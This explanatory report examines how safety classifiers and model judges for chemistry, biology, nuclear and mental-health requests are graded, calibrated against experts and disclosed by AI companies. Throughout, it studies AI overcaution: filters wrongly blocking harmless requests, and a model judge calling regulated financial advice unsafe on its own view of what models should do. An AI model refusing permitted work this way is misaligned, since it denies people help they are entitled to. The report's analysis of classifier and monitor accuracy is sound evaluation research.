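A grader who cannot check whether an answer is correct has to judge it by its appearance. A long answer with technical vocabulary, exact quantities and numbered steps looks dangerous even if it would not work, while a short, correct one may look harmless. If developers train a classifier on such ratings, it learns to recognise the style of dangerous advice more than its substance.

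Scoring guides can cause the same problem. On one of Anthropic's virology tests, Mythos 5 scored slightly below older models, partly because its shorter answers left out small steps that earned points. Anthropic did not regard this as a real loss of ability. Active Site's first count had a similar weakness, because a person who requested the right fragments along with several wrong ones still passed.

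Even experts cannot always judge an answer by reading it. The specialists who tested Mythos 5 on chemistry had to recalculate its figures to tell which ones it had made up. This is slow, and a crowdworker, or a general-purpose model with the same gap in its knowledge as Mythos 5, may not be able to do it at all.

A developer may still want to refuse when the answer would be wrong. The request may reveal an intention to hurt people, a later model may get the answer right, and a bungled experiment can injure bystanders. These are reasons for a policy of refusing, but they do not make the wrong answer uplift. Attempts at misuse are not evidence of uplift either. Anthropic disclosed five cases of possible weapons-related research in September but, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), did not take them as evidence of "the imminence of biological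 threats currently uplifted by Claude".

### Public and withheld evidence

The evidence from Active Site is unusually open. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance and published their success criteria, how many people succeeded, and the limits of their analysis. Outsiders can see how uncertain the result is, and researchers with access to the notebooks and conversations have already corrected part of it.

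Companies publish much less about their own assessments. Anthropic's system card gives test scores and summarises expert opinions but leaves out the plans the experts judged, so readers cannot check whether those plans were technically sound. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) omits proprietary information, preliminary analyses and details that could help attackers. Mowshowitz noted that the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August risk report but had not.

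Some secrecy is necessary, because proof that a dangerous answer is correct would be dangerous to publish. But a company can disclose who graded the answers, how many people took part and what the comparison group used without disclosing the answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models that covers what the tests measure, how developers run them and how the results affect decisions.

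SecureBio, which tests models before release, withholds hazardous material but states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results.

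## Review by domain experts

A chemist could quickly tell a company that triethanolamine is an ordinary cosmetics ingredient. Getting the mistaken rule or label to a chemist is harder, as is checking that the chemist's verdict is better than the one it replaces.

### Where experts can act

Expert review takes the least effort when it starts with the text of the rules, because correcting one line can correct thousands of labels. A reviewer can mark each factual claim and give it a source, a date and, where the law matters, a country. For example, the reviewer would mark "Melatonin is a prescription drug" as true in Britain and false in the United States.

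Experts can also settle labels that the labellers disagree on. They should check a random sample of the undisputed labels too, because labellers who share a misconception will agree on the wrong label.

In an audit, an expert reads a sample of what the system blocked and allowed. Suppose a filter handles a million requests, wrongly blocks 10,000 and lets five disallowed ones through. A toxicologist who reads 100 blocked requests will find that nearly all are harmless, and by checking them against the rules can start to tell which were blocked because of false beliefs and which out of deliberate caution. The five misses are much harder to find, because a random sample of 1,000 allowed requests has only about a 1-in-200 chance of including one. The auditor has to look in likely places, such as requests that scored just below the cut-off, or subjects like chlorine that the rules may have left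 out.

Appeals could reveal errors that no auditor thought to look for, since a pharmacist will often notice at once that a refusal rests on a mistake about a drug. But the appeals that Anthropic reports are against account bans, so they don't include pharmacists who were refused an answer but kept their accounts. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but the figures don't separate mistakes about hazards from other grounds for a ban, such as opening an account in an unsupported country.

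### Which expert for which question

| Specialist | A question they can answer | A question for someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicologist | How much of this substance harms a person, and by what route? | May a shop sell it? |
| Clinician | Would a patient who followed this advice come to harm? | Could the same facts help someone make a weapon? |
| Biosecurity specialist | Would this answer remove a real obstacle for an attacker? | Is this the usual treatment for the disease? |
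| Regulatory lawyer | Which law covers this product, where, and with what exemptions? | How poisonous is it? |

A question about pool chlorine should go to both a toxicologist, who can confirm that the gas is dangerous, and a lawyer, who can confirm that pool owners may buy the product. Expertise in one row rarely carries over to another.

Clinicians may be most useful for reviewing cases that fall between harmless and dangerous. HealthDay reported on a test in which three chatbots gave no direct answers to very-high-risk questions about suicide but did not meaningfully distinguish the intermediate levels of risk.

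The most detailed public account of specialists working on a classifier concerns nuclear weapons, where governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, spent a year testing Claude. During that time they drew up a list of signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The list had to distinguish such conversations from those about nuclear energy, medicine and policy, and the agency wrote it in a form it could legally share with a private company.

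Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and wrote hundreds of test prompts based on the agency's examples. NNSA staff checked the results against the expected labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones.

Anthropic took this to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but the test can't establish that. Overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign, and a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of benign conversations would have about a one-in-five chance of making no errors on 80 of them. In live use, the classifier did wrongly flag some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several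 flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of the news. The specialists had supplied good indicators, but neither they nor Anthropic had foreseen everything people would ask.

### Ranking cases and placing them on a scale

Experts cannot read millions of conversations, so developers often use a model judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. Experts score a small sample, and the developer compares their scores with the judge's. A judge is calibrated if its scores match the experts' scores, so an answer they would give 40 out of 100 also gets about 40 from the judge. A judge that ranks every answer correctly can still be badly calibrated if its scores are consistently too high or too low.

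In this invented example, a higher score means a more harmful answer, and the judge scores everything 20 points too high.

| Answer | Expert's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 |
| B | 25 | 45 |
| C | 40 | 60 |
| D | 55 | 75 |
| E | 70 | 90 |

The judge ranks the answers in the same order as the expert, so it can be relied on to identify the worst one. But if the company blocks every answer that scores above 50, it would block D and E using the expert's scores, and C as well using the judge's.

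Kappa measures agreement on verdicts such as "block" and "allow", after allowing for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the two agree on four answers out of five, or 80%. The expert blocks 40% of answers and the judge 60%, so by chance they would both block 24% and both allow 24%, agreeing on 48%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.62.

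Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly everything gets the same label. If two reviewers each label a random 95% of requests safe, they will agree about 90% of the time, but their kappa will be about zero. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a model judge gave identical labels to 90% of 1,050 exchanges, but kappa was only 0.72 because one label was much more common than the other.

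The intraclass correlation (ICC) does a similar job for scores. It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between scorers + leftover variance)

In the table, the variance between answers is 562.5, the variance between the two scorers' averages is 200, and no variance is left over. The ICC is 562.5 / 762.5, or about 0.74. This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement. The consistency version leaves out the variance between scorers and gives this judge a perfect 1.

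An ICC also depends on how much the answers vary. If the expert's scores had been 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50, the same 20-point error would have produced an ICC of 0.24. A low ICC can therefore mean that the scorers disagree a lot or that the answers hardly differ.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four model judges with three people trained in psychiatry. The judges ranked models well on the guidance they gave users, with consistency between 0.85 and 0.95, but their scores were too high. GPT-4o's were about 0.8 points too high on a five-point scale, which a developer can largely correct by subtracting the difference. On safety, the judges' scores were at most about 0.25 points too high, but their consistency was between 0.26 and 0.69, and subtraction can't correct errors in ranking. The low consistency may be partly due to a lack of variation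 in the safety scores, since the human scorers gave all nine models an average of at least 4.46 out of 5.

### Three specialists and a model judge

In September, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison for chemistry and biology in *FUSE*. They tested 12 commercial models and used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the main judge. Three specialists in chemical and biological safety then scored 50 conversations for defence and 50 answers for harm, without knowing which model had produced them or how the judge had scored them.

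A defence score measures how well a model held its limits while a tester kept pressing it throughout a conversation, so a higher score means a safer model. A higher harm score means a more dangerous answer, because it measures how complete and usable the answer is.

| | Defence (higher is safer) | Harm (higher is more harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the specialists (ICC) | 0.912 | 0.853 |
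| Match between the judge's ranking and theirs (1 is perfect) | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Specialists' average score | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Difference | +23.8 | +18.4 |

The judge's scores were too high on both scales. Its defence scores made the models look safer than the specialists thought they were, while its harm scores made the answers look more dangerous.

Subtracting the average difference would not fix this, because the error varies by case. The next table groups the items by the specialists' majority verdict and gives the median difference between the judge's score and theirs.

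| Specialists' verdict | Judge's error on defence | Judge's error on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

The judge's defence scores were about right when the model's safeguards had worked but far too high when they had failed. Its harm scores were about right for dangerous answers but more than 30 points too high for harmless ones. Subtracting 18.4 points from every harm score would leave the safe answers about 13 points too high and the unsafe ones about 16 points too low. A developer who relied on both sets of scores uncorrected could overlook failed safeguards and also restrict harmless chemistry.

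The questions may explain some of the exaggeration. In the harm test, 84 of the 200 questions came from LabSafety Bench and 66 from a set about laboratory protocols. Answers earn points under the scoring guide for completeness, practicality and easily available materials. A thorough answer about storing solvents safely could earn many of these points even though it contains nothing to misuse. The specialists were apparently better at allowing for this.

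The specialists' scores were an imperfect standard for the judge. One specialist scored in steps of five and never used the top of the harm scale. When Jin and colleagues stretched that person's harm scores to the full range, the judge's average error fell from 18.4 to 15.4 points. The specialists agreed least on how far an answer went beyond what is already public, which is close to the question of uplift. Their averages on that item were 4.4, 4.1 and 9.8 out of 25.

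Jin and colleagues sensibly use the judge, GPT-4o-mini, only to rank models and not to measure absolute risk, but even the ranking needs some care. GPT-4o-mini scored the harm of answers from GPT models about 8 points above the average of five other model judges, compared with 1 to 3 points above it for other companies' models. On defence, the rankings from four of those five judges matched GPT-4o-mini's slightly better than the specialists' ranking did, so agreement among models is a poor substitute for review by domain experts.

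### Advice in regulated fields

Model judges also disagree with one another, to a degree that depends on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (May 2026) gave six model judges two groups of answers to score. One group contained 300 answers about automated decisions, such as hiring, and advice in regulated fields, such as finance. The other contained 56 answers to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa and works with any number of scorers.

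The judges' agreement on whether an answer in English was safe, measured by alpha, was 0.60 for the violence group and −0.04 for the regulated group, which is no better than chance. Raw agreement in the regulated group was still 74% because most of the judges called nearly everything safe.

One judge could account for most of the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the regulated answers unsafe because, in its view, a language model should not give such advice. If five judges called every answer safe and a sixth called three-quarters of them unsafe, pairs of judges would agree 75% of the time on average, which is almost exactly the measured figure. A financial adviser could say whether a particular piece of advice would lose somebody money, but could not prove Haiku's reason wrong, because it is a view about what models should do.

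Other inconsistencies are harder to defend. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one answer unsafe in Hindi because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no expert labels, so their results show that the judges are inconsistent but not which judge is right. They concluded that model judges are better suited to clear, visible signals than to questions that depend on context. A refusal is easy to spot, but only someone who knows the tax rules would notice that an answer omits a condition on a tax allowance.

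### Objections to expert review

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. Although the psychiatrists first practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, they agreed little on any of the eight qualities they rated, which ranged from empathy to likely harm (intraclass correlations of 0.09 to 0.30). They disagreed most about answers that touched on suicide, self-harm and psychosis.

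Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists held different views of good care. One gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 for professional boundaries because the models had not reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. An average of the two would represent neither view, and Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving such disagreements instead of averaging them.

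This is a serious problem for anyone who wants experts to define a good answer. It matters less for correcting factual errors, because the dose at which paracetamol damages the liver does not depend on a doctor's philosophy of care. The specialists in *FUSE* used a more concrete scoring guide and agreed far more closely, although their cases probably also varied more, which raises an ICC. They still disagreed about what is already public, so factual questions can divide experts too. A company can send factual disputes back for more evidence and pass disputes about values to whoever is responsible for the policy.

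Experts are expensive, but a large AI company can easily afford them. The scorers in Badawi and colleagues' study needed 80 to 170 hours to rate 10,000 answers on seven qualities, about 30 to 60 seconds per answer. At a hypothetical rate of £100 an hour, that would cost £8,000 to £17,000. Experts could not read every conversation, but they don't need to. An expert who checks 400 randomly chosen labels can estimate the share of wrong ones to within about five percentage points, whether the dataset contains 10,000 labels or 10 million.

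Experts can also write the criteria and leave most of the scoring to others. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for answering people who show signs of psychosis. Non-specialists then applied the criteria, agreed fairly well, and produced consensus scores for testing model judges. A single model judge matched those scores slightly better than a panel of several did. Agreement among non-specialists shows that the criteria are clear, but not that a psychiatrist would have applied them the same way.

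**Experts may defend their own field's access.** A virologist who uses Claude every day has a reason to call virology questions harmless. People who work to prevent attacks, or an agency like the NNSA, may lean the other way. The evidence does not suggest that specialists automatically treat questions in their own field as harmless. BioTIER recommends that models refuse nearly half of its prompts for almost everyone. The specialists in *FUSE* found less harm in the answers than the judge did, but they also found weaker defences, which is not what we would expect from people trying to play down the danger. However, the experts in both cases work on safety, and a panel of drug developers might answer differently. A company can put experts with opposing interests on the same panel, publish those interests, and ask for a source whenever they state a fact.

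**Existing labels may anchor the reviewers.** This may have happened to the bankers who checked ExpGuard, but it is the easiest problem to solve, since the company only has to hide the labels. The specialists in *FUSE* worked without seeing the judge's scores. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three annotators labelled answers without seeing the automated results or one another's labels, and discussed disagreements only after recording their first decisions. This kept their judgements independent, but they were experts in evaluating AI safety, not in chemistry or medicine. A company could also plant labels it knows to be wrong and count how many its reviewers catch.

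**Experts cannot settle how much risk is acceptable.** The weight given to each kind of error is a value judgement. A review form can keep facts and values apart by asking what the substance does, what the law is and what the answer would enable, but not whether the model should reply. The company then has to decide that itself and cannot present its decision as a scientific finding.

### What companies disclose about their reviewers

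OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes its expert review in unusual detail. The company drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them contributed by writing model answers, analysing and rating responses, and giving general advice. External experts also reviewed the company's definitions and policies. When clinicians judged whether a response was desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If half the responses were desirable, that would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54.

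The nuclear project is nearly as well documented, apart from the secret parts. Anthropic names the agency and describes what each side did, but doesn't say how many specialists took part or how often they disagreed. For the August revision of Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic mentions only "a diverse range of internal and external experts", and doesn't say how many there were, what their fields were or what they changed. Anthropic says its Safeguards team handles appeals against bans, and doesn't mention any specialist reviewers on the help page.

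No published study appears to isolate the effect of expert review on refusals. In OpenAI's project, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, but these are different models with different training. OpenAI also estimated that undesired responses fell by 65% to 80% from an earlier version of GPT-5. That comparison is closer, but it measures how well responses follow guidelines that the experts had helped review, and OpenAI changed the training as well. Undesired responses also differ from refusals, and in a crisis a bare refusal may itself be undesirable. Anthropic revised the rules, the training data and the classifier together in August, and did not report on a nuclear classifier built without the agency's indicators.

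The AIMS experiment comes closest to a clean comparison because it changed only the labels a classifier was trained on. But the new labels came from students of language technology, not specialists in the hazards.

A direct test would not be very difficult. A developer could have toxicologists and lawyers correct a copy of one set of rules and labels, then train one classifier on the original and an otherwise identical one on the corrected copy. Other experts, who had not seen either version, would label the test requests. The developer would then set both classifiers to miss the same share of disallowed requests and count how many legitimate ones each blocked.
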